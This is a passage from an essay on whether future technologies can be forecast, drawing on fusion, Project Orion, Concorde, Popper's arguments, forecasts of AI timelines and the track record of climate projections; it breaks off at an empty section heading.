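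The record for magnetic machines has hardly improved since. Going further with the same design required a much larger machine, ITER, which a group of governments is building in France. Its 2024 schedule put the first experiments with power-plant fuel in 2039. In December 2022, a laser laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy out of a fuel pellet with a laser pulse that delivered 2.05 megajoules, but the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

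In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration showed how much forecast dates depend on spending. It published five schedules for developing fusion power, which assumed the same physics but different levels of spending. The fastest had a demonstration reactor running around 1990, and the slowest, which kept spending roughly level, never produced one. By the 1990s the government was spending less than the slowest schedule assumed, after adjusting for inflation.

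### Project Orion and supersonic airliners

The second and fourth premises, about usefulness and lasting barriers, can fail even when the engineering looks promising. Project Orion was an American study, from 1958 to 1965, of a spaceship that would explode small nuclear bombs behind itself so that the blasts pushed against a heavy plate with shock absorbers. Its designers expected an effective exhaust speed of about 20 kilometres a second or more, compared with 4.4 for hydrogen and oxygen. By the rocket equation, a ship gaining 30 kilometres a second would start at about 4.5 times its final mass, rather than the more than 900 times needed with hydrogen and oxygen. In 1959 the team used chemical explosives to fly a small model to a height of more than 50 metres, but nobody tested the nuclear version.

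In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which made Orion's flights illegal. The project lost its funding two years later. Freeman Dyson, a physicist on the project, blamed the treaty's supporters but also the Defense Department, NASA's leaders and his fellow scientists. The treaty alone does not explain why nobody has built such a ship, since France and China refused to sign it, kept testing bombs in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, and did not build one either. No government has wanted fast travel to the planets enough to pay for one and accept the fallout.

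Supersonic airliners got much further. Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in about three and a half hours from the 1970s until 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and the only airlines that bought it were the state airlines of Britain and France, the countries that built it. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for seven months. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the US government banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban in June 2025.

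Neither case refutes the completion conjecture. Engineers achieved supersonic passenger flight, and Bostrom never said that people would keep using a capability. Orion might not count as a basic capability, since some other engine could one day take people to the planets as quickly. But because the conjecture is compatible with both cases, it is little help to a forecaster. To predict in 1970 how people would cross the Atlantic in 2010, a forecaster needed to know about fuel prices, noise and the demand for cheap seats.

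### Floridi's objection

The philosopher Luciano Floridi complains that people who warn of superintelligent machines treat a bare possibility as a probability. When Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", Floridi agreed in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, but said the same was true of the arrival of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he contrasts two uses of "could". A person who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and the same person could be a butterfly dreaming of being human. Both are logically possible, but the person has reason to expect only the illness.

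This is a good objection to an argument that goes straight from the first premise to the conclusion, but not to one that also defends the other premises. Floridi's own view of AI needs support too. He accepts that "true AI" is not logically impossible but calls it "utterly implausible", because "we have no idea how we might begin to engineer it". As a claim about methods, this is much less convincing now. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) considered it plausible that by 2030 engineers would use methods close to the present ones to build AI that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Floridi may mean more than this by "true AI", since he says computers lack understanding and consciousness, and test results don't settle whether he is right about that.

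Some replies to him are no better. The Next Web (2016) argued that something can still happen even if it hasn't happened yet, and cited Moore's law. The first point only restates that the thing is possible, and the appeal to Moore's law needs an explanation of how more transistors on a chip would produce a mind.

### Long horizons and many builders

Bostrom gives a better answer in a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible or only that it will come soon. If it is difficult, he asks, will people still be without it in fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand? He adds that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others kept growing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform.

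A simple calculation shows why time helps. If the chance that somebody builds the technology is p in each year, the chance that somebody has built it after n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per year | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | almost 100% |

Competing builders raise p, the chance per year that someone succeeds. Ten independent teams that each have a 0.1 percent chance per year are together almost as likely to succeed as one team with a 1 percent chance.

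Over 500 years, a forecaster who is sure that the yearly chance is at least 1 percent can ignore its exact value. Over 20 years, the cumulative chance ranges from 2 to 64 percent depending on p, so the forecast adds little to the guess about p. Most obstacles that seem temporary in a long view also last for decades. The American ban on supersonic flight over land stood for 52 years before the order to repeal it. The treaty that stopped Orion has been in force for more than 60 years, and Bhabha's prediction about fusion is more than 70 years old. A forecaster looking 20 to 50 years ahead cannot assume that such obstacles will go away in time.

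Some technologies have few builders, and those builders may not be independent. Only three programmes seriously attempted a supersonic airliner, and the 1973 oil crisis hurt the prospects of all such aircraft at once. In nuclear physics, every team before 1938 lacked the same discovery, nuclear fission. Leaving a race to build a technology is dangerous only if the winners gain something important. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner and did not suffer for it, because Boeing's slower 747 sold far better than Concorde.

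Even with unlimited time, a technology may never arrive, because research may end first. Bostrom says he once argued that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster this century below 25 percent, counting both human extinction and a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Spread evenly, 25 percent a century is about 0.29 percent a year. If that risk never fell and any such disaster ended research, a technology with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of arriving would have only about a one in four chance of ever arriving. Bostrom does not expect the risk to stay constant, and thinks it might fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. He also considers the possibility that a single world government, with no outside rivals to overtake it, halts development.

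### Distance and speed

Suppose a technology's performance has to rise by a factor R to reach some goal, and that it doubles every D years. The time needed is

t = D × log₂ R

The physical limit can help a forecaster set an upper bound on R, but it contains no information about D. In the fusion example R was about 4, so a D of two and a quarter years gives a wait of four and a half years. If progress stops, D becomes infinite and there is no date, however small R is. Likewise, nobody could have worked out from Shannon's theorem that practical codes were 45 years away.

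Bostrom suggests that the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future, and compares it to a journey. A forecaster may not be able to say where a traveller will be after one hour, but can be certain that she will have reached her destination after five. This is possible because the distance and her usual speed are known. For a technology that nobody has built, the forecaster knows at best the distance, and not how fast development will go.

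The goal is also rarely to reach a physical limit, since a technology can be useful long before it comes near one. The first useful reactor did not have to be the best possible reactor. In estimating when AI would match highly skilled adults, Shah and colleagues cited the physical limits calculated by Lloyd and by Krauss and Starkman, but concluded that present computers are too far from those limits to affect the estimate meaningfully. They based their view that 2030 is plausible partly on how fast computing power, data and algorithms have been improving, and on whether those rates could last another five years.

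## Whether claims about future possibilities are scientific

Neither Bostrom's completion conjecture nor Drexler's First Law specifies a date, so no failure so far can count decisively against either. Critics sometimes call such claims unscientific, usually on grounds that go back to Karl Popper. In the 1930s he proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. In the 1950s he argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because history depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.

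### Prohibitions and existence claims

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. One working machine anywhere would refute it, but no number of failed machines could prove it, because nobody can search the whole world. In contrast, one white raven would prove the statement "there are white ravens", but no number of black ravens could refute it. Similarly, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

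Popper required scientific statements to be refutable, so he classed bare existence claims as "metaphysical", by which he did not mean false or useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he accepted that unscientific theories could be enlightening.

A ceiling claim is a prohibition. Landauer's limit, for example, rules out any memory that erases bits while dissipating less than kT ln 2 of energy per bit on average. A possibility claim is an existence claim that is unusually hard to refute. Searching the whole universe and finding no desktop factory would refute the claim that one exists, but not the claim that somebody could build one.

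In practice, a ceiling is harder to refute than this logic suggests. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the discovery of Neptune to make the general point. Nineteenth-century astronomers used Newton's laws to calculate where an unseen planet must be, and Johann Galle found it there. Popper regarded this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if Galle had seen nothing, astronomers would have kept Newton's laws and blamed the atmosphere, or supposed that something was hiding the planet.

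The superconducting circuits that dissipated less than the Landauer limit did not refute it, because they ran reversibly and the limit applies only to erasure. This defence is fair because Landauer tied his result to erasure from the start. If he had added that condition after seeing the circuits, the limit would have become harder to refute but less informative. Popper asked scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. People who propose limits on technology can do the same, as Hoeneisen and Mead did by restricting theirs to one kind of transistor.

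Some proposed limits could be refuted in principle, but nobody can attempt it in practice. Existing computers are many orders of magnitude below the limits Lloyd calculated for his "ultimate laptop", so the fact that none has exceeded them is no evidence that they are correct. The evidence comes from other experiments that have tested quantum mechanics and relativity.

### Testing a possibility through its calculations

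Popper considered an objection to his rule. Chemists had used the periodic table to infer that an undiscovered element with atomic number 72 must exist, which looks like a scientific claim of bare existence. He replied that this claim alone had not enabled anyone to find the element. Searches failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists had been looking among the rare-earth metals, but Bohr's theory implied that the element would resemble zirconium. In 1923 Dirk Coster and George de Hevesy found it in zirconium ore and called it hafnium. The existence claim had become testable as part of a larger theory, because discovering that the element was a rare earth would have counted against that theory.

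A design can make a possibility claim refutable. "Some rocket could reach orbit" is a bare existence claim. A rocket design lets us make the universal claim that any rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres a second and a starting mass 8.5 times its final mass gains about 9.4 kilometres a second in empty space. One rocket that met this description and fell short would refute the claim.

Critics can also test a design before anyone builds it. They can check the algebra, measure the quantities that go into it, or try out a component. Engineers later measured Tsiolkovsky's exhaust speed, and the Japanese team tried out a component when it moved single silicon atoms. Critics can check the calculations in these ways even if, as Drexler holds, such work is engineering and not science.

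When a design fails, its advocate can always fall back on the general claim that some other design would work. This is legitimate if other designs do support the claim, as they did after von Braun's gliders failed. But an advocate who abandons each failed design without ever becoming less confident is doing the equivalent of what Popper objected to in Marxists, who rescued their theory from failed predictions by adding ad hoc assumptions. Although the general claim remains irrefutable, there is no good reason to believe it if every design that supported it has failed.

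### What a date adds

Adding a deadline to a possibility claim makes it refutable and also turns it into an arrival claim. Four statements about fusion power show the difference.

| Statement | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No fusion plant can ever supply a grid | One plant that does | Nothing conclusive |
| Some fusion plant could supply a grid | Nothing conclusive | One plant that does |
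| A controlled fusion plant will run by the end of 1975 | No plant by then | A plant by then |
| If a government spends a stated sum each year, a plant will run by the end of 1990 | The money spent and no plant by then | The money spent and a plant by then |

Homi Bhabha's 1955 prediction was similar to the statement about 1975, and it failed. Few physicists concluded from this that fusion power was impossible. Because the prediction had a deadline, it depended on funding and the behaviour of hot gases as well as on the laws of nature, so its failure was not evidence against those laws.

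The statement with a budget resembles the fastest American schedule of 1976. There was no demonstration reactor by 1990, but the government had not spent the money the schedule called for, so nobody learned whether the schedule was sound. A conditional projection can be refuted only if its condition is met. Forecasters who attach a long list of demanding conditions to a date therefore take little risk of being proved wrong, however precise the date looks.

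Probabilistic forecasts raise a further difficulty, which Popper also discussed. If a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of a landing on Mars by a certain year, neither outcome contradicts the forecast. Checking the forecaster's calibration requires a series of 50 percent forecasts, to see whether about half of the predicted events happen.

### Popper's argument about history

*The Poverty of Historicism* appeared as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By historicism Popper meant the view that the main aim of social science is to predict history by finding its laws or trends. His chief target was Marxism, which as a teenager he had briefly accepted. In the preface to the book he claimed to have refuted historicism on logical grounds, in five steps. Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, quotes them in full and uses them against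 forecasts of AI:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a social science that predicts history as theoretical physics predicts the motions of bodies.
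5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is mistaken, and historicism collapses.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". In *Can we predict the future course of history?*, the blogger naimisha_forest uses the internet as an example, arguing that anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957.

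Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim, that nobody can have future knowledge now, is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. The article compares the argument to a teacher telling a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the right answer to a question whose right answer he does not know. The teacher's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains such questions. The article's author would bet that people will discover a great deal that nobody expects, and denies only that logic can establish this. Popper had put the point conditionally ("if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge"), so the objection weakens his claim to a purely logical refutation more than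 it weakens his practical conclusion.

### The machine that forecasts itself

In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper also claimed to prove the second step formally. He credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. The proof concerns a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to forecast its own future results.

Suppose a computer starts at nine o'clock to predict what it will print at noon. What it prints depends on everything it does in between, including making the prediction. If it can find the answer only by going through all those steps, it cannot finish before noon, which is too late for a prediction. Adding a second computer to predict the first does not help if the two exchange results, because together they form a larger predictor with the same problem. Popper extended this reasoning to a whole society of scientists and concluded that no society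 can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

In a related puzzle, someone connects a computer to a device that beeps if, and only if, the computer predicts silence. The computer's predictions about the device will always be wrong, even if both machines are deterministic. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that the puzzle shows only that nobody can make a correct prediction while acting to defeat it. Technology forecasters are not usually in that position, although a published forecast can affect what happens, for example by persuading a rival laboratory to start work.

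The time-limit argument is stronger, but it applies only where there is no shortcut. A computer searching for the smallest prime number above a trillion, for example, has to do the search to find the answer, 1,000,000,000,039. But it can put limits on the answer before it starts. The answer must be odd. It must also be below two trillion, because mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that there is always a prime between a whole number greater than one and its double.

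We can establish limits on many discoveries before anyone knows how to make them. Nobody in 1948 could have written down the turbo codes of 1993, but Shannon had already proved that no code could communicate reliably above a channel's capacity. Such a bound still depends on present knowledge being right. Popper's second step still applies here, because nobody can rule out a discovery that changes the premises, as the discovery of radioactivity did for Kelvin's model of the Earth.

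### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that people will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel because he has just done so. According to MacIntyre, one cannot predict an invention without saying what it is, and saying what it is amounts to inventing it. He was writing about radically new concepts, and did not deny that engineers can sometimes foresee improved versions of things they already have.

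The wheel suits his argument unusually well, because a good description of a wheel is almost enough to make one. Many inventions take years of work to build after someone has described them. The Mises Wire article mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, before anyone knew of nuclear chain reactions. Even the Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without describing a wheel, that one person would some day move a load that then took ten.

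Forecasters can specify a capability without specifying the method. Shah and colleagues did this when they compared future AI with highly skilled adults, a comparison that can be tested without knowing how the machine works. But the description has to include a way to measure success. If forecasters predict only "a machine that truly understands", people can disagree afterwards about whether it has arrived.

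MacIntyre's example still shows a gap in any inventory of future technology, which can include only capabilities that someone has thought of. In 1800 nobody could have predicted that people would read the sequence of a gene, because nobody had the concept of a gene. In Bostrom's picture of a box filling with sand, there may be corners that nobody can yet name. These could make a forecast of society in a century wrong even if every item on the forecaster's list is correct.

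### Laws, trends and the reach of the argument

Popper's third step is also broader than the first two can support. Knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing every feature of it. Popper recognised this in the same preface, where he wrote that his argument rules out predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. It still allows predictions "that certain developments will take place under certain conditions", such as those an economist makes when testing a theory. Projections from physical limits have this conditional form.

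Popper thought historicists went wrong by confusing laws with trends. A law holds everywhere and always, so scientists can combine it with a description of present conditions to make a prediction. A trend describes a particular period, and it can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Historicists were impressed that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's explanation was that the solar system is well isolated and repeats the same motions. Few systems are like that, and he was certain that modern society is not.

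A claim about a physical ceiling can hold for a system that is neither isolated nor repetitive. An astronomer must know the current positions and motions of the Earth and Moon to predict an eclipse, but a physicist can apply Landauer's limit to the computers of 2100 without describing the society that will build them, because the limit follows from what physical law prohibits that kind of machine from doing. Popper's argument about history therefore does not apply to claims about ceilings, except in that the laws themselves might need revision.

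His argument is far more damaging to arrival claims. The date of the first reactor, for example, depended on the discovery of fission, which nobody could have derived from the physics of 1933. Drexler's First Law is especially vulnerable to it because the law is a claim about history, although the limits it refers to come from physics. Despite its name, the law can have exceptions. The airliners of 2026, for instance, are slower than Concorde was in 1976, and so further from any physical limit on speed.

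Popper's contrast between laws and trends can make trends seem less useful than they are. Someone who understood why processor clock speeds were rising could have predicted that they would keep rising as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. Popper allowed conditional predictions of this kind. The industry's roadmap projected the trend forward without that condition.

The cost records that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied are a bigger problem for the second step. Each fall in a technology's cost depended partly on improvements that nobody had described in advance, yet the total fall was often regular enough to forecast roughly. An insurer can likewise estimate how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. So people can sometimes predict how fast knowledge will grow without predicting what it will contain. Popper could rightly reply that no known law guarantees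 the regularity. The past trend is still evidence for a forecast that extends it, but that evidence weakens as the forecast goes further beyond the data and into conditions unlike those of the past.

### Bengio on dated forecasts

In *Superintelligence*, an essay on his blog, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, distinguished possibility from timing, much as one can distinguish possibility claims from arrival claims. The essay is undated, but he apparently wrote it in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, because he was responding to an article published in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* on 23 January that year. According to the article, AI could surpass the human brain by 2029 and would be a billion times smarter by the middle of the century. Bengio replied that there was "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall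 for decades, as it has on the unification of the forces of physics, or speed up after a breakthrough, as it did with deep learning. He advised readers to be more suspicious of a forecast the more precise it seemed.

Of the two forecasts from *La Presse*, the one about 2029 is refutable, as Popper's test requires, if its author says what counts as surpassing the brain, but it lacks a good reason for choosing that year. Nobody can test the one about the middle of the century, even in 2050, because there is no scale on which one mind is a billion times smarter than another.

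Bengio was much more confident about what is possible. He argued that people can build AI at least as intelligent as themselves, because brains are complex machines and prove that this level of intelligence can exist. He concluded that AI smarter than humans is possible too, because machines could have more data and memory than people and fewer of the biases that evolution left in human reasoning. The existence of human brains supports only the claim that AI can match people, so his claim that AI can exceed them depends on those advantages.

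He doubted that machines could become *wildly* more intelligent, because many computing problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If each extra item in a scheduling problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish a limit on machine intelligence, because nobody has proved that such problems always require exponential time, and an approximate answer is often good enough.

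Bengio's view of the timing soon changed. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that leading researchers, himself included, had revised their estimates after seeing systems like ChatGPT. They had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. He had updated his judgement because of unexpected results, not because he had found a law of AI progress, and he still gave a wide range instead of a year. The change gives forecasters reason to doubt the earlier estimates and not to hold any estimate of this kind too firmly.

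### Judgement in the inexact sciences

The philosophers Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher had argued decades earlier that judgements like Bengio's could have a place in science. In *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (1959), which grew out of work at the RAND Corporation, they held that a field can make rational predictions without exact laws. Economists and engineers often rely on what Helmer and Rescher called quasi-laws, generalisations that remain valid despite an exception if someone can explain what was special about it. "Airlines buy the aircraft that carry passengers most cheaply" would be a quasi-law. Concorde was an exception, which can be explained by the fact that only state airlines bought it.

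Helmer and Rescher also thought that predictions need less support than explanations. A good explanation has to make it credible that the event would happen, whereas a prediction is useful if it is more credible than the alternatives. Experts can make such predictions from background knowledge that they could never write out as a theory. Their record helps show whether to trust them, in particular whether the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Helmer later helped develop the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own.

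This is a reasonable defence of forecasts in fields where experts make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right. It works less well for the arrival of a new technology, which happens only once. Nobody has a record of predicting the arrival of superintelligence. Experts may have records on easier questions, such as how well next year's systems will do on a test, but skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to forecasting thirty years ahead.

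### Disagreements about history

Bostrom used surveys of AI researchers to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. In 2025, the political scientists Fisher and Severini criticised these surveys for a further weakness, which is that people who think the question is silly are less likely to answer it. They also point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised.

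Fisher and Severini argue more broadly that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly about history and philosophy, and only secondarily about the technology. Some "transformationalists" think the change is inevitable, while others think it is only likely. Some sceptics expect slower progress, and others doubt that anyone can make useful long-term predictions. Fisher and Severini say that both sides have to answer three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to forecast, and whether technological progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

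Fisher and Severini are right that experts who agree about existing systems can still disagree about the next fifty years, and that knowing how a neural network works does not make someone an expert on the history of technology. But their three questions are more open to evidence than they acknowledge. Researchers can test whether a machine can do a specified job, even if whether it has "genuine" intelligence may be a question for philosophers, and most of the predicted effects on society depend on whether it can do the job. Researchers can also learn how far ahead it makes sense to forecast by checking how accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead.

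Fisher and Severini describe growth as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold back other work until somebody removes them. They cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that continues, research effort must double every 13 years to keep technology improving at the same percentage rate. The estimate does not determine the future, since effort might grow faster or slower than that, but it shows that people who disagree about the pace of progress can look for measurements that would change their minds.

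Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in the inevitability of human-level AI could help bring it about by leading companies and states to race to build it first. If human-level AI then arrived, its arrival would be poor evidence that it had been inevitable.

### Speculative ethics

Writers on ethics face a practical version of the problem because they have to choose which possible technologies to discuss. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, compared Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with a mainstream American report on nanotechnology and found that both used storytelling methods from science fiction. Drexler starts from a single imagined invention, the assembler, and describes a world that follows from it, with clean factories and machines that repair cells. Without assessing whether assemblers would work, López argues that the story makes their arrival seem unavoidable, which gets in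 the way of judging the ethical and social effects of nanotechnology.

In his 2007 paper *If and Then*, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised arguments that begin with a remote possibility and end with a demand for immediate action. We can reasonably say that *if* people could stop ageing, *then* they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. But enthusiasts drop the "if", so that anyone who doubts the research seems to be an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann added that attention to ethics is scarce, and that people who give it to implausible futures have less for existing technologies.

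Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that a ban on speculative cases would leave scientists without ethical guidance on where their work might lead. It would also rule out some valuable discussions, since unlikely cases can help people work out what they care about. She thought ethicists should choose topics by the value of discussing them, not only by how likely the technology is.

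Nordmann's complaint about the missing "if" is correct, and Roache's reply is compatible with it. How much attention a remote possibility deserves depends on how bad or good it would be, and on whether people could still prepare after it became likely. Rules for distributing immortality treatments can probably wait until a treatment exists. Laws and international agreements take years to negotiate, so waiting for proof could leave too little time. In the essay in which he rejected dated forecasts, Bengio used this reasoning to argue that governments should start regulating AI better right away because nobody knew how fast it would advance.

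## The comparison with climate projections

Governments plan around estimates of the temperature in 2100, even though, as Popper argued, nobody can predict what people will have discovered by then. If that is reasonable, it may be equally reasonable to plan around forecasts of AI. Max Daniel, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, began arguing about this online in late 2020. Masrani had used Popper's argument to attack *longtermism*, the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future.

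### Degree or kind

Daniel pointed out that Popper had allowed predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, and he asked why those were not enough for longtermists. An AI forecaster can estimate when a brain's worth of computing would reach a given price if Moore's law continued, just as climate researchers can estimate when the Earth would become uninhabitable if present trends continued. Daniel admitted that "a brain's worth" is hard to define, but thought "uninhabitable" was too. Nobody has observed either human-level AI or six degrees of global warming. He concluded, in a line that Masrani quotes, that climate change and AI safety "differ in degree but not in kind".

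He also argued that planners need to know more than the physics of warming. How much harm a given amount of warming does in 2100 depends on the state of fusion power, carbon capture and relations between the United States and China decades earlier. He thought planners who considered only the predictable parts would repeat the mistakes of *The Limits to Growth*.

Masrani replied that climate predictions differ in kind from AI predictions because they rest on laws, while AI predictions rest on trends. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity will still work then. Climate scientists can rely on the greenhouse effect and on the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, which gives the amount of water vapour that air can hold at each temperature. Nothing guarantees that Moore's law will continue. Masrani compared people who extrapolate it to a parent whose child is one foot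 tall at age one and two feet tall at age two, and who expects the child to be fifty feet tall at fifty. He thought *The Limits to Growth* had failed for this reason, and he made the same complaint about Daniel's sentence on an uninhabitable Earth, since a trend in emissions can stop too.

A claim derived from a physical limit, such as Landauer's, is better founded than an extrapolated trend by Masrani's own test. But a limit only bounds an outcome. The second law of thermodynamics, for example, implies that sunlight cannot heat the Earth above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,500 °C. That limit on global warming is valid but far too high to help anyone plan a sea wall. Climate scientists can give planners more useful projections because they have equations for the temperature itself.

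### How a climate projection works

Averaged over its surface, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre. Over time it must radiate the same amount back to space, because otherwise it would keep warming or cooling. A body at absolute temperature T radiates

σT⁴

watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting this equal to 240 gives 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The average temperature at the surface is actually about 15 °C. Greenhouse gases account for the difference, because they absorb infrared radiation from the warm ground and send part of it back down.

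Extra carbon dioxide (CO₂) upsets the balance by reducing the heat that escapes. Scientists call the size of this change the *radiative forcing*, and for CO₂ it is approximately

ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀)

watts per square metre, where C₀ is the old concentration and C the new one. Gunnar Myhre and colleagues published this formula in 1998, after calculating in detail how the gas absorbs infrared at different wavelengths. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7 watts per square metre, and doubling it again adds only another 3.7. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) reports that CO₂ rose by 15.6 parts per million between 2019 and 2025. That brought it to about 426, compared with about 280 before industrialisation, so the forcing from CO₂ alone is now about 2.2 watts per square metre.

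The planet then warms until it again radiates as much as it absorbs. The *climate sensitivity*, S, is the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂, so

ΔT = S × ΔF / 3.7

If nothing else changed, S would be a little over 1 °C. But each degree of warming lets the air hold about 7 percent more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate for S of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. At the best estimate, today's CO₂ concentration would eventually warm the planet by about 1.8 °C, not counting the effects of other gases or of pollution particles that reflect sunlight. The oceans delay this warming because they take centuries to heat up.

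Clouds are the main reason the range is so wide. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, while high, thin ones warm it by trapping heat. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes typically about 100 kilometres across, far larger than most clouds. Modellers therefore represent clouds with approximate rules and adjust some of the numbers in those rules until the model resembles the observed climate. Masrani's description fits the forcing formula well but the sensitivity less well, because nobody can yet derive from basic laws how clouds behave across the whole planet.

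The last input is a scenario for future emissions.

### Seventeen old projections

Climate modellers have been publishing projections for more than fifty years, long enough to check how the early ones turned out. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures measured after each was published, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten matched the measurements to within the margin of error, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

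A model can represent the climate accurately and still project the wrong temperature if people emit less than the scenario assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced per unit of forcing with how much the real climate produced. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. This comparison corrects for errors in the assumed emissions and in how much CO₂ the oceans and forests were assumed to absorb, since both affect forcing.

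The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they considered perhaps the most plausible, projected 54 percent more warming by 2017 than occurred. Its forcing grew 27 percent too fast, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that governments agreed, from 1987 onward, to phase out. After correcting for the forcing, the projected warming is still about 20 percent too high, which is within the margin of error.

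The correction improved the projections less than the rise from 10 to 14 suggests. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction, which corresponds to a typical error of about 30 percent. More projections passed the second test probably in part because the real forcing is uncertain, which widens the margins of error.

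Some early successes were also lucky. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their climates respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO₂, which made the forcing too weak, and the two errors roughly cancelled. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the most accurate of the early projections, by John Sawyer in 1972, "somewhat fortuitous". Yet these modellers forecast warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extrapolating the temperature record would have given the wrong direction, which is good evidence for Masrani's distinction between laws and trends.

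Later comparisons are mixed. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026, gives observed warming since 1984 as 0.23 °C per decade, against 0.29 in Hansen's middle scenario. The scenario therefore warmed 26 percent too fast, a smaller error than the 2017 figure, although the starting year differs. Models from around 2020 did worse than the previous generation. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that on average they warmed about 25 percent faster than observed over 55 years, because some had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C.

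The IPCC responded by making its own assessment of future warming instead of averaging the models. RealClimate shows that the models fit past warming better after it removes those whose response to rising CO₂ falls outside the IPCC's range. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since the IPCC used past warming to help set that range. Some researchers think the hot models may have been right. *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports a new way of grading models that favours the hot ones and implies warming of 3.25 °C under existing policies instead of 2.6 °C. The grading method will need independent checks, but the dispute shows that models with similar records can project considerably different amounts of future warming.

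### Silver's doubts

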